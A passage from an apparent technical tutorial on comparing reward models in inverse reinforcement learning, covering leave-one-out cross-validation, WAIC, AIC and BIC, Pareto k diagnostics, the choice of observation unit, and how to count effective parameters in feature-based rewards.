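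With all ten choices, the model gives A a probability of 9/12 and B 3/12, so lpd is 8 log(9/12) + 2 log(3/12), or −5.07. If we leave out one A, seven A's and two B's remain, and the probability of the missing A is 8/11; the same calculation for a missing B gives 2/11. Exact leave-one-out is therefore 8 log(8/11) + 2 log(2/11), or −5.96. For WAIC, the variance of the log probability is 0.031 for each A and 0.308 for each B, so the total penalty is 0.86.

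AIC and BIC start from the best-fitting probability, 0.8, and its log-likelihood of −5.00. Dividing them by −2 puts them on the same scale.

| Criterion | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | −5.96 | 0.88 |
| WAIC (elpd scale) | −5.93 | 0.86 |
| Minus half AIC | −6.00 | 1.00 |
| Minus half BIC | −6.16 | 1.15 |

The three predictive criteria agree to within 0.07, even with only ten observations. BIC approximates the log marginal likelihood, which here is exactly log(1/495), or −6.20. The one free reward difference counts as 0.88 effective parameters because the prior supplies some of the information. The two B observations account for 0.64 of that 0.88, so most of the correction comes from a fifth of the data.

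### Why rare choices break importance sampling

The importance weight for leaving out a B is $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of B. It is large when $q$ is near zero, and there the posterior density of $q$ is proportional to $q$ raised to the power (count of B + prior count − 1). The chance that the weight exceeds $r$ is the chance that $q$ is below $1/r$, which shrinks like $r^{-(\text{count}+\text{prior count})}$. Comparing this with the Pareto tail gives

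$$k = \frac{1}{\text{count of B} + \text{prior count}}$$

In the ten-choice example, $k$ is 1/3 for each B and 1/9 for each A, so importance sampling works well. With a single B, its $k$ rises to 1/2, or to 0.91 if the prior count is 0.1 instead of 1. The formula for this $k$ does not include the number of A's, so recording thousands more would not lower it.

Suppose there are nine A's and one B, with prior counts of 0.1. Without the B, only the weak prior gives B any probability, and its exact leave-one-out probability is 0.1/9.2, or 0.011. About half of the leave-one-out posterior lies below $q = 0.00006$, but on average only one of 4,000 draws from the full posterior falls in that region. If none does, the average importance weight is about 47 instead of the correct 92, so the estimated log probability of B is about −3.8 instead of −4.5. This error usually makes the model look better than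 it is.

Researchers more often put a normal prior on rewards. In theory this makes the tail light, but in practice the tail is still heavy when the prior is wide. If the reward difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the effective tail shape near a difference of $d$ is about 1/(count of B + $d/\sigma^2$). Bajgar and colleagues used a standard deviation of 10 for each reward in their grid worlds. If the reward difference had that standard deviation and the count of B were 1, the tail shape would still be above 0.9 over the range that 4,000 draws can reach.

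Rewards with shared features are less fragile, since a choice at one junction also informs the weights used at every other. But the problem returns whenever a single choice is the only evidence limiting a weight in one direction. If drivers avoided toll roads on every trip except one, that trip alone stops the data from favouring an ever more negative weight on tolls. Leaving it out changes the posterior so drastically that draws from the original cannot approximate the new one.

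### Thresholds and remedies

The loo package estimates $k$ for each observation. Users once compared these estimates with fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The journal version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a threshold that depends on the number of draws, $S$, and the package now uses the smaller of 0.7 and $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more.

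| Pareto k | Estimate for that observation |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Reliable |
| Between the threshold and 0.7 | Unreliable, but more draws may help |
| 0.7 to 1 | Large bias |
| 1 or more | Not well defined, because the weights have no finite mean |

The package assumes that the draws are close to independent. PolicyWalk's draws are so strongly correlated that Bajgar and colleagues collected a million of them, compared with 1,000 from ValueWalk. Using the raw count can therefore make the threshold too lenient.

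When some values of $k$ are too high, one remedy is moment matching, which shifts and rescales the existing draws to bring them closer to the leave-one-out posterior. This avoids a new MCMC run, but each transformed draw is a new set of reward weights, so the planning problem has to be solved again for each one. By default, the package allows up to 30 rounds of moment matching per observation.

The researcher can also rerun the sampler without the problematic observation. Each rerun takes about as long as the original run, so this makes sense for a few observations. If there are more than about ten, $K$-fold cross-validation is faster. The researcher splits the data into $K$ parts, often ten, and predicts each part from a posterior based on the rest. With ten parts, the scores are slightly pessimistic because each fit uses only nine tenths of the data. Based on the grid-world timings at 144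 states, ten Hamiltonian PolicyWalk runs of 4,000 effective draws would take more than eight days on one machine, though they can run in parallel.

A researcher can also change the choice model so that single actions have less influence. If the model assumes that the person picks one of the two actions at random 2% of the time, each action has a probability of at least 0.01 and no importance weight can exceed 100. The score then applies to the new choice model, so every feature set in the comparison should use that model.

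High values of $k$ also identify the observations that most affect the posterior. According to Vehtari and colleagues, very high values often indicate outliers, data-processing mistakes or a misspecified model. In route data, the cause might be a faulty GPS trace or a driver who was lost. Their manual also treats an effective number of parameters above the actual number as a sign of a badly misspecified model, but with rare choices a very weak prior can produce the same result. This happens in the example with nine A's and one B, which has one free parameter and an exact effective number of 2.4, even though the softmax model can represent any probability of B.

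The same diagnostic can test a fast approximation to the posterior, with importance weights equal to the true posterior density divided by the approximate one. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) describes this check and the same thresholds, and cautions that a high $k$ does not always make an approximation useless. For leave-one-out, the loo package multiplies these weights by the leave-one-out weights, so one value of $k$ per observation reflects both sources of error. This correction does not work for AVRIL, because its single estimate of the action values makes the rows identical and reweighting them has no effect.

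### Why PSIS-LOO is usually the better choice

In theory WAIC and leave-one-out converge as data accumulate. In the paper that introduced PSIS-LOO, Vehtari and colleagues explain the difference in finite samples by expanding both as series. For one observation, let $m$, $v$, $c_3$ and $c_4$ be the first four cumulants of its log probability across the posterior. The first two are the mean and variance, while the others describe asymmetry and heavy tails. The series are

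$$\text{leave-one-out} = m - \tfrac{v}{2} + \tfrac{c_3}{6} - \tfrac{c_4}{24} + \dots$$

$$\text{WAIC} = m - \tfrac{v}{2} + \tfrac{c_3}{6} + \tfrac{c_4}{24} + \dots$$

$$\text{lpd} = m + \tfrac{v}{2} + \tfrac{c_3}{6} + \tfrac{c_4}{24} + \dots$$

WAIC corrects the variance term of lpd but leaves the later terms unchanged. When those terms are large, the WAIC score is biased towards lpd, which is too optimistic. They are large when priors are weak or observations are influential, and importance sampling is also less reliable in these situations.

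In the example with choices of A and B, WAIC overstates exact leave-one-out by only 0.02 when there are eight A's, two B's and a uniform prior. With nine A's, one B and prior counts of 0.1, it overstates it by 0.97 (−4.70 compared with −5.67). Nearly all of that gap comes from the single B, whose log probability is −3.56 by WAIC and −4.52 exactly. Plain importance sampling with 4,000 draws would often be wrong by a similar amount, but the researcher would see from the high $k$ that the estimate was unreliable.

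This warning is a large part of the case for PSIS-LOO. WAIC has only a rule of thumb, based on simulations, that the penalty is unreliable if any observation's variance exceeds 0.4. The rule catches this example, where the variance for the B is 1.33, but it has less theoretical support than $k$ and doesn't measure how wrong the result might be. Computing more terms of the series would reduce WAIC's bias, but Vehtari and colleagues found the extra terms too noisy to estimate from a finite number of draws. Computing both criteria from the same table takes almost no time, so there is little reason to report WAIC alone.

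### Does leave-one-out recognise a simple truth?

Even exact leave-one-out has a property that some researchers consider a serious fault. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, studied data that agree perfectly with a simple model. They argue that such data should always support the simple model, and that the support should keep increasing, without limit, as more such data are added.

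One of their examples translates easily into rewards. In the simple model, the person has no preference between A and B and chooses each with probability 1/2. The larger model has a free reward difference, with the uniform prior from before. In the data, the person chooses A exactly half the time. The table compares the simple model's advantage in leave-one-out score with its advantage in log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the Bayes factor.

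| Choices, half of them A | Leave-one-out advantage | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 4.38 |

The Bayes factor in favor of the simple model keeps growing with more data, but that model's leave-one-out advantage never passes 1. With 100 choices, leaving out an A leaves 49 A's and 50 B's, so the larger model gives the missing A a probability of 50/101. This is slightly less than 1/2 and lowers its log score by about 0.01 per choice, or about 1 in total. With 1,000 choices, the loss per choice is ten times smaller, so the total is still about 1. Gronau and Wagenmakers convert the advantage to a model weight by exponentiating the scores, and the simple model's weight approaches 0.731 as the number of choices grows. They note that AIC gives the same limit.

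In another of their examples, the person always takes A, and the simple model predicts that they always will. A softmax reward can only approach this behaviour as the reward difference grows. The simple model's advantage now converges to the larger model's prior count for B, so the prior matters even with unlimited data. With a prior count of 0.5, the limit is only 0.5 and the advantage approaches it from above, so each further A slightly weakens the case for "always A".

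Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection”*, replied that this property is well known and matters little in practice. They reject reducing a comparison to one number and do not recommend the model weights that Gronau and Wagenmakers used. They argue that leave-one-out is meant for the usual situation, in which none of the candidates is true. When a simple model is true and nested in a larger one, the larger model's estimate of the reward difference converges to zero with more data, and the two models come to make the same predictions. The choice between them then hardly matters. Vehtari and colleagues typically prefer the larger model, as long as it has a sensible prior and passes its checks, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty.

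They also suggest stacking, which chooses the mixture of models with the best leave-one-out score. In both examples above, stacking gives the simple model all the weight at every sample size. This answers the objection about limited support. However, someone who takes B 1% of the time will produce ten A's in a row about 90% of the time, and stacking would then put all its weight on a model in which B is impossible. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out treats the recorded data as representative of future data, so it can fail when rare events are missing from the record. They add that cross-validation is a poor way to choose between models whose true performance is nearly equal, because the uncertainty in the scores is too large.

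In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) answered that the disagreement is partly about goals. They write that researchers in mathematical psychology build models to understand how people think, and that prediction is mostly a means to that end. They also deny that Bayes factors require one candidate to be true, since prior probabilities can express how plausible the models are relative to each other. They object that stacking treats models and parameters differently, although the boundary between them is often arbitrary. If one splits a parameter's range into three intervals and calls each a model, Bayesian model averaging gives the same predictions as before, provided the priors match, but stacking may not.

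The reply by Vehtari and colleagues is persuasive if a researcher is choosing reward features to predict routes. A surplus feature with a weight near zero does little harm, and a leave-one-out difference of 1 is well below 4, the threshold under which Vehtari treats a difference as small. The reply is less persuasive if the researcher wants to know whether drivers care about left turns at all, because a leave-one-out score can never provide strong evidence that they don't. A Bayes factor can provide such evidence, but its size depends on how wide a prior the researcher puts on the left-turn weight.

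The rejoinder also reports a proposal by Shiffrin and Chandramouli that avoids part of the dispute. They replace the hypothesis of exactly zero with a small interval around zero, compare it with a hypothesis that does not overlap it, and show that leave-one-out is then consistent. For left turns, one model would restrict the weight to values too small to matter, and the other would exclude those values. The researcher must decide in advance what counts as too small, for instance the equivalent of two seconds of travel time per turn.

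## What counts as one observation: a step, a trajectory or a person

Suppose 20 people each provide 10 demonstrations of 30 steps. The data contain 6,000 actions, 200 trajectories and 20 people, and a researcher could use any of these counts as the number of observations, $n$. The choice doesn't affect the log-likelihood, which sums the same 6,000 log probabilities in each case, or the basic form of AIC, which doesn't contain $n$. It does affect the other criteria, because BIC and AICc contain $n$, TIC needs a variance across observations, and WAIC and PSIS-LOO need a log-likelihood for each observation.

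| Unit | $n$ | BIC penalty per weight | Extra term in AICc for five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Trajectory | 200 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Step | 6,000 | 8.7 | 0.01 |

### The choice of n in BIC

The softmax choice model treats actions as independent once the states and weights are known. If everyone shares one reward, each step adds information about its weights, which is an argument for setting $n$ to 6,000, the number of steps. But BIC corresponds to a prior with as much information as one observation, so choosing $n$ also means choosing a prior. If an observation is a person rather than a step, the prior is 300 times as informative and its standard deviation is about 17 times smaller. With 300 steps per person, the penalties from counting steps and counting people differ by log 300, or 5.7 per weight, no matter how many people are recruited.

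The choice of observation can reverse a published result. In their Tower of Hanoi study, Gupta and colleagues treated each trajectory as one observation and divided 200 attempts at the puzzle into six groups of 27 to 41. In one version of their analysis, which allowed rewards in only eight states, the model that adds the program's ratings to the action values has nine parameters, and the model that uses the ratings alone has one. The larger model has the lower BIC in five of the six groups, by 1.6 to 17.7 units.

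Counting moves instead of attempts would raise the larger model's relative penalty by eight times the log of the average number of moves per attempt. Each position in the puzzle allows at most three moves, so even random guessing has a deviance of at most 2.2 per move. Given the published scores, attempts must therefore average at least ten moves. This would add at least 18.4 to the relative penalty, so the one-parameter model would have the better score in all six groups.

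Statistical packages also differ in which sample size they use, as do textbooks. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022) report in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* that, for clustered data, SPSS, R and Mplus use the total number of observations, while a standard SAS procedure uses the number of clusters.

Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), in *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, argue that a simple definition of sample size is not meaningful when some parameters vary between people. *An iterative algorithm for joint covariate and random effect selection* (2016) states the resulting rule. The penalty for an average weight is the log of the number of people if individuals vary around it, and the log of the total number of observations if everyone shares it.

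To see why, suppose people's weights on tolls vary around an average $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. If each of a person's $m$ steps carries information $c$ about that person's weight, the average estimated from $J$ people has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{1}{J}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{1}{mc}\right)$$

Collecting more steps per person shrinks only the second term. With $\tau = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and 20 people taking 300 steps each, the standard error is 0.119. Ten times as many steps per person would reduce it only to 0.113, while ten times as many people would reduce it to 0.038. If everyone had the same weight, $\tau$ would be zero and extra steps would help as much as extra people.

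Cho and colleagues derived a similar rule for two-level models with Gaussian noise. Each variance or covariance of the personal weights adds the log of the number of people to the penalty, as does each effect of a fixed trait such as age. Suppose the weights on time and tolls vary between people but the weight on hills does not. The model has three average weights, two variances and a covariance. With log 6,000 for the hills weight and log 20 for each of the other five parameters, the total penalty is 23.7. It would be 52.2 using 6,000 throughout and 18.0 using 20 throughout. The argument about information should also apply to softmax choices, although they are not Gaussian.

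The rule is less reliable when a model allows variation between people that doesn't exist. Cho and colleagues show that the information about a variance then grows with the square of the number of observations per person. For a single unnecessary variance in this dataset, the penalty should be log(300² × 20), or 14.4, instead of 3.0. The right penalty depends on whether people differ, which the researcher may be trying to find out.

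An alternative is to estimate an effective $n$ between the number of subjects and the number of observations, as Jones (2011) does in *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data*. If every two observations from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the effective $n$ for the 6,000 steps would be about 376, and the penalty would be 5.9 per weight. Jones's method is for continuous measurements, so this figure is only a rough guide for choices.

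### Predicting a move, a trip or a stranger

For WAIC and PSIS-LOO, the unit determines which prediction the score measures. Leaving out a step tests the prediction of one move in a trajectory whose other 29 steps are in the data. Those steps may show where the driver is heading or that they are in a hurry. Leaving out a trajectory tests the prediction of a new trip by a person with nine recorded trips. Leaving out a person tests predictions for someone with no recorded trips. An app that updates directions during a trip needs to predict the next move, while a city that is planning a toll needs to predict the behaviour of drivers who aren't in the data.

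The choice of observation unit matters most when people differ. Suppose 20 people each choose between A and B ten times. Ten people always take A, and the other ten always take B. One model gives everyone the same probability of taking A, and the other gives each person a separate probability. Both use uniform priors.

| Held-out data | Shared probability | Personal probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
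| One choice | −139.6 | −19.1 | 120.6 |
| One person, joint score for ten choices | −144.4 | −48.0 | 96.4 |
| One person, separate score for each choice | −149.3 | −138.6 | 10.7 |

The personal model gives a held-out A a probability of 10/11 if the person's other nine choices were all A's, but only 1/2 if it has no other choices from that person. Scoring a new person's ten choices jointly lets the model update on each choice before predicting the next, so the probability of ten A's is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. Scoring each choice separately leaves out this updating and hides most of the model's advantage.

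AIC has the same problem in this example. The shared model has one parameter and a maximised log-likelihood of −138.6. Its score for one held-out choice at a time is 1.0 lower, as AIC would predict, but its separate-choice score for new people is 10.7 lower. Each person's ten choices are identical and carry no more information about the population than one choice would, so AIC's penalty is about ten times too small for predicting new people.

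In *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, Vehtari (2019) found a similar pattern in the weekly weights of 30 young rats. When he left out one weighing at a time, a model with a single growth line for all rats scored 108.8 below a model with a line for each rat. The gap fell to 7.5, with a standard error of 4.9, when he left out whole rats and scored each weighing separately. It was 80.9 when he scored each left-out rat's weighings jointly. These choices changed the strength of the evidence but not the ranking of his three models. Vehtari writes that joint scores are often better when leaving out whole groups.

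### Conditional and marginal likelihood

A hierarchical reward model gives person $j$ their own weights $\theta_j$ and assumes that these come from a population distribution, such as a normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The conditional likelihood takes the personal weights as given, while the marginal likelihood averages over the weights a person might have:

$$p(y_j \mid \theta_j) = \prod_t \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{jt} \mid s_{jt})$$

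$$p(y_j \mid \mu, \Sigma) = \int p(y_j \mid \theta_j)\, p(\theta_j \mid \mu, \Sigma)\, d\theta_j$$

This marginal likelihood still depends on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, unlike the one that BIC approximates, which averages over every parameter.

Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, show that WAIC corresponds to leaving out one unit from a known cluster if it uses the conditional likelihood, and to leaving out a whole cluster, here a person, if it uses the marginal likelihood. Merkle et al. recommend the marginal version as the default because researchers usually want to generalise beyond the people they observed. Users of Stan and similar programs typically get the conditional version, often without realising it, because these programs sample each person's parameters along with all the other parameters.

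In one of their examples, 316 people answered 24 questions about whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. Five models differed in whether they used a person's sex and score on an anger questionnaire. Marginal WAIC and PSIS-LOO clearly showed that the models without the anger score predicted worse. The conditional versions were too noisy to separate the models, even with 10,000 posterior draws. This is probably because a person's other 23 answers already show how aggressive they are, so the anger score adds little. Similarly, a term that makes the weight on hills depend on age could look useless when a researcher leaves out single steps, but matter a great deal for predicting people outside the data.

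Their other example compared nine models of test scores from 295 Dutch students, using DIC, an older criterion related to WAIC. Two models had the best DIC values under the marginal version and the worst under the conditional version.

If each person provides only one trajectory, leaving it out removes all the data on that person, so a conditional WAIC with trajectories as units has no justification. Merkle and colleagues illustrate this with a standard dataset of one result for each of eight schools. After they multiplied the results by four, exact leave-one-out gave 86.0 on the deviance scale and marginal WAIC gave 85.5, but conditional WAIC gave 68.7.

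The integral usually has no exact solution. Merkle and colleagues approximate it by evaluating the likelihood at a few well-chosen points, and found 11 enough when each person had one personal parameter. When the parameters are reward weights, each point requires solving a planning problem. A grid with 11 points for each of three personal weights would have 1,331 points per person. The points can stay the same for every posterior draw, so if all the weights are personal, 20 people require solving 26,620 planning problems. With six weights per person, there would be more than 35 million.

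### Why leaving out a person gives a high Pareto k

To leave out a whole person, importance sampling weights each posterior draw by the reciprocal of the product of the likelihoods of everything that person did. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) notes that these weights tend to be unstable.

The example with A and B shows how quickly this happens. For a person who took A every time in $m$ choices, the posterior density of the probability $q$ of A is proportional to $q^m$, and the importance weight for leaving the person out is $1/q^m$. The chance that this weight exceeds $r$ is $r^{-(m+1)/m}$, so

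$$k = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Leaving out one of ten choices gives a $k$ of 1/11, or 0.09, but leaving out all ten gives 0.91. Even for a person with only three choices, all identical, leaving out all three puts $k$ above the 0.7 threshold. $k$ is high in these cases because the full posterior puts $q$ close to 1, so few of its draws have a small $q$, whereas without the person's data every value of $q$ is equally likely.

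*Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) recommends integrating out the personal parameters before computing the importance weights. In the example, the probability of ten A's is then 1/11 for every draw, so all the weights are equal and the problem disappears. In a model that also estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the weights still vary, but removing one of many people usually changes the population distribution much less than it changes that person's own parameters.

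Riha and colleagues compared 11 strategies on simulated and real data and found that standard PSIS was often unreliable for whole groups. Integrating over each group's own parameters made every importance sampling method much more reliable. The good option that needed the least computation was often a Laplace approximation to each group's integral followed by PSIS, though it can be biased. Bridge sampling, which estimates the integral with draws from two distributions, was more accurate but slower. Even refitting the model without each group could fail if the integral was inaccurate. When the group is a person, the left-out person's reward weights have to come from the population distribution, and very few random draws from it will fit 300 recorded moves well.

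### Four models of people tracking a moving target

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, used WAIC with the trial as the unit. They reanalysed an experiment in which three people followed a blurred, randomly moving target with a computer mouse. Their four models form a nested sequence:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
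| Kalman filter | An ideal estimate of the target's position from noisy vision |
| Optimal actor | Cursor movements with motor noise, and a cost for distance from the target |
| Bounded actor | A cost for the effort of moving |
| Subjective actor | Beliefs about the target's motion that may be wrong |

The step from the optimal to the bounded actor changes the feature set from squared distance alone to squared distance plus squared control effort. The last step changes the person's beliefs but not the reward features. The randomness in these models comes from Gaussian noise in perception and movement, not from a softmax.

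WAIC requires observations that are independent given the parameters, and single time steps are not independent here. The researcher cannot see what the person perceived, so the prediction for each step depends on all the earlier positions in the trial. Straub and Rothkopf therefore computed one log-likelihood per trial of about 1,000 steps. They fitted each person separately, so the scores measure how well the model predicts new trials by the same person.

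The two models without an effort cost had the worst scores, and the subjective actor had the best for all three people. Straub and Rothkopf converted the scores to Akaike weights, which sum to one across models and are proportional to $\exp(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is a model's WAIC minus the best WAIC. The subjective actor's weight was above 0.98 for each person. Such weights overstate certainty. With a single rival, a gap of 7.8 on the deviance scale, or 3.9 in elpd, is enough to give a weight of 0.98.

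The WAIC formula in Straub and Rothkopf's paper adds the variance term to the log predictive density. On the elpd scale, the formula must subtract this term, as Vehtari and colleagues' definition does, because adding it would reward a model for its flexibility. Straub and Rothkopf computed their scores with ArviZ, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

Other evidence favours the subjective actor over the Kalman filter. The same people had taken a conventional forced-choice test, which measured how precisely they could see the target by having them compare the positions of targets shown one after the other. At the five higher contrasts, the Kalman filter's estimates of visual uncertainty were on average 3.46 times the conventional ones, compared with 2.39 times for the subjective actor. The remaining discrepancy suggests that even the best of the four models is incomplete.

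In a second dataset, three people followed a target with a finger while a device recorded the motion. The subjective actor had the best WAIC for two of them and the bounded actor for the third. This experiment had five conditions with different amounts of target motion, so Straub and Rothkopf also fitted the models to four conditions and predicted the fifth, which is a harder test than predicting another trial from a condition already used for fitting. The subjective actor again had the highest log-likelihood, and its estimates of visual uncertainty were the most consistent across conditions.

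They also checked whether WAIC could identify the model that generated a dataset. They simulated 20 datasets from the bounded and subjective actors, varying effort costs and motor noise, then fitted all four models. The generating model always had the best score. The two models without effort costs overestimated visual uncertainty because they could fit the effects of effort only as poor vision.

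All of these likelihoods assume that the noise is independent between time steps, at 60 steps per second. Straub and Rothkopf call this a simplification and acknowledge that it may inflate the WAIC values, though they see no reason for it to favour one model systematically. Using whole trials as units does not remove the problem, because each trial's likelihood makes the same assumption. If correlated noise made the differences between models ten times too large, a gap of 7.8 should be 0.78, and the better model's weight when compared with one rival would fall from 0.98 to 0.60. The simulations cannot show how serious the problem is, because their noise was generated independently at each time step.

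## How many parameters a feature-based reward has

AIC and BIC add a penalty for every fitted weight. But the number of weights overstates the effective number of parameters, which is the amount of freedom used to fit the data, when some weights have no effect on behaviour, duplicate each other or barely move from their prior values. The count is too low when a researcher tries many features, keeps a few and counts only those.

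### Reward changes that leave choices the same

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. If a change to the reward raises or lowers all the values in a state equally, behaviour stays the same. Potential-based shaping is a change of this kind. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

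If $Q(s,a)$ solves the soft Bellman equations for the old reward, then $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ solves them for the new one. Every action in state $s$ loses the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the likelihood is therefore flat along a subspace of rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculated the size of this subspace in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, a table of unrestricted rewards has $nm$ entries. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour determines only $n(m-1)$ quantities, and the remaining $n$ correspond to the potentials. For example, a town with 100 junctions and three exits from each has 300 rewards, of which behaviour can determine 200. Economists often remove the surplus by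 fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an assumption that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, attributes to Magnac and Thesmar. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the reward also depends on the next state, one can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing behaviour, as long as its expected value stays the same.

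A weighted sum of a few features has this problem only if some combination of the features has the form of a shaping term. One plausible feature, "progress" (the reduction in distance to the destination), has this form. Without discounting, the total progress on a completed trip equals the initial distance whichever route the driver takes, so a weight on progress cannot affect the choice of route.

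Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is also a form of shaping if the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below one, because a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state produces it. A constant is also harmless in episodes of fixed length, but not when people's actions determine when an episode ends. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for reward learning, includes an example in which an agent can move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The agent should continue if every reward is +1 and stop at once if every reward is −1, although the two rewards differ only by a constant.

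Route choice is a task of this second type. A constant of −0.1 per road lowers the log odds of a 14-road route against a 10-road route by 0.4, so the constant is a real parameter that measures dislike of routes with many roads. Shaping also needs care at the end of an episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition that the potential is zero in terminal states. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating the end as a state that repeats forever with zero reward, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

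Many models also include a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the action values inside the softmax. Doubling all the reward weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so a model with $k$ free weights and a free $\beta$ has only $k$ effective parameters. The formulas used here avoid this redundancy by fixing $\beta$ at 1. If the researcher instead fixes the weight on travel time at −1, $\beta$ counts as a parameter. Two groups of drivers with the same reward but separate coefficients need one extra parameter, for the ratio between the coefficients.

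The scale of the reward is harder to learn from people who always act optimally. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which behaviour is optimal. In a softmax model with $\beta$ fixed, larger weights make choices more predictable, so the data contain information about scale.

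### Counting the remaining directions

The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the expected log-likelihood falls as the weights move away from their current values. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the expected log-likelihood falls. When the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, the matrix for one trip is the covariance matrix of the routes' feature totals under the model.

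Take the commuter whose 20-, 25- and 30-minute routes have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Suppose a researcher uses four features:

- travel time, in units of five minutes
- tolls, which are $1 on the 25-minute route and zero on the others
- total cost, which is the toll plus $1 for every five minutes
- progress, which is the same on all three routes

In this order, the information matrix for one trip is

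$$F = \frac{1}{49}\begin{pmatrix} 26 & 6 & 32 & 0 \\ 6 & 10 & 16 & 0 \\ 32 & 16 & 48 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row is the sum of the first two and the fourth is zero, so the rank is 2. The AIC penalty should be 4 instead of 8, and with 21 trips the BIC penalty should be 6.1 instead of 12.2. The simplest way to get the right count is to drop total cost and progress, which leaves a regular model with the same predictions.

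Adding another feature could not raise the rank while the data cover only these three routes, because three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom. That is also why travel time and the coin could reproduce the commuter's record exactly. Trips from other neighbourhoods would help separate features that coincide on these routes by accident, such as time and hills, but would not help with total cost, which is redundant by definition.

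For a task with many steps, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the list of expected feature totals, discounted if necessary, that follow action $a$ in state $s$. The information is then

$$F = \sum_{i,t} \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{it})}\left[\mu(s_{it}, a)\right]$$

The researcher finds $\mu$ from the fitted policy, takes its covariance across the available actions at each recorded state, and adds up the results. Moving the weights in a direction with zero information changes all the action values within each recorded state by the same amount. States that people never reach contribute nothing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that behaviour cannot identify rewards in those states.

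This method depends on choices being random. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a person who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not how much better it is. Neural rewards require the learning coefficient instead of the rank, because the rank can change with the weights.

### Features that rarely vary or vary together

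Suppose a toll bridge was an option on only a few of the recorded trips, and on each of them the model without a bridge feature gives the bridge a probability of one half. Each such trip adds 0.25 to the information about a weight on the bridge. With a normal prior of standard deviation $\tau$, the weight counts as roughly

$$\frac{I}{I + 1/\tau^2}$$

parameters, where $I$ is the total information. Gelman and colleagues derive this ratio for the mean of normal data, and it carries over to softmax weights when the log-likelihood is close to a parabola.

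| Trips with the bridge as an option | Information | Effective parameters with $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.98 |

Two features that vary together can also count as fewer than two parameters. Suppose travel time and distance have a correlation of 0.99 across the available routes, and each has information of 20 after rescaling. The information is then 39.8 in the direction that raises both weights equally and 0.2 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. With $\tau = 1$, these directions count as 0.975 and 0.167 parameters, so the pair counts as about 1.14.

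These reductions come from the prior and mostly disappear under maximum likelihood. As shown in the derivation of AIC, each weight adds about one unit of optimism in a large sample, whatever the curvature of the log-likelihood. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 therefore still count as two parameters, even though their separate weights are very uncertain. A rare feature also counts as a full parameter. If only two trips offered the bridge and the true weight is zero, fitting it raises the log-likelihood of the record by 0.69 on average, more than the large-sample value of 0.5. In half of such records, both trips use the bridge or both avoid it, and the likelihood has no maximum.

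An AIC user should therefore leave a direction out of the parameter count only if it has exactly zero information. Software that calculates a rank has to treat very small values as zero because of rounding error. If its tolerance is too large, it could count travel time and distance as one parameter when they should count as two for AIC.

### Weights that an L1 penalty sets to zero

An L1 penalty, also called the lasso, subtracts a multiple of the weights' absolute sizes from the log-likelihood:

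$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \left[\ell(\theta) - \lambda \sum_k |\theta_k|\right]$$

An L1 penalty sets some reward weights exactly to zero and shrinks the rest, so we can't directly use the total number of weights as the parameter count or apply the usual AIC derivation.

In linear regression, statisticians define the degrees of freedom of a fitting method by how closely its predictions $\hat y_i$ follow the data $y_i$:

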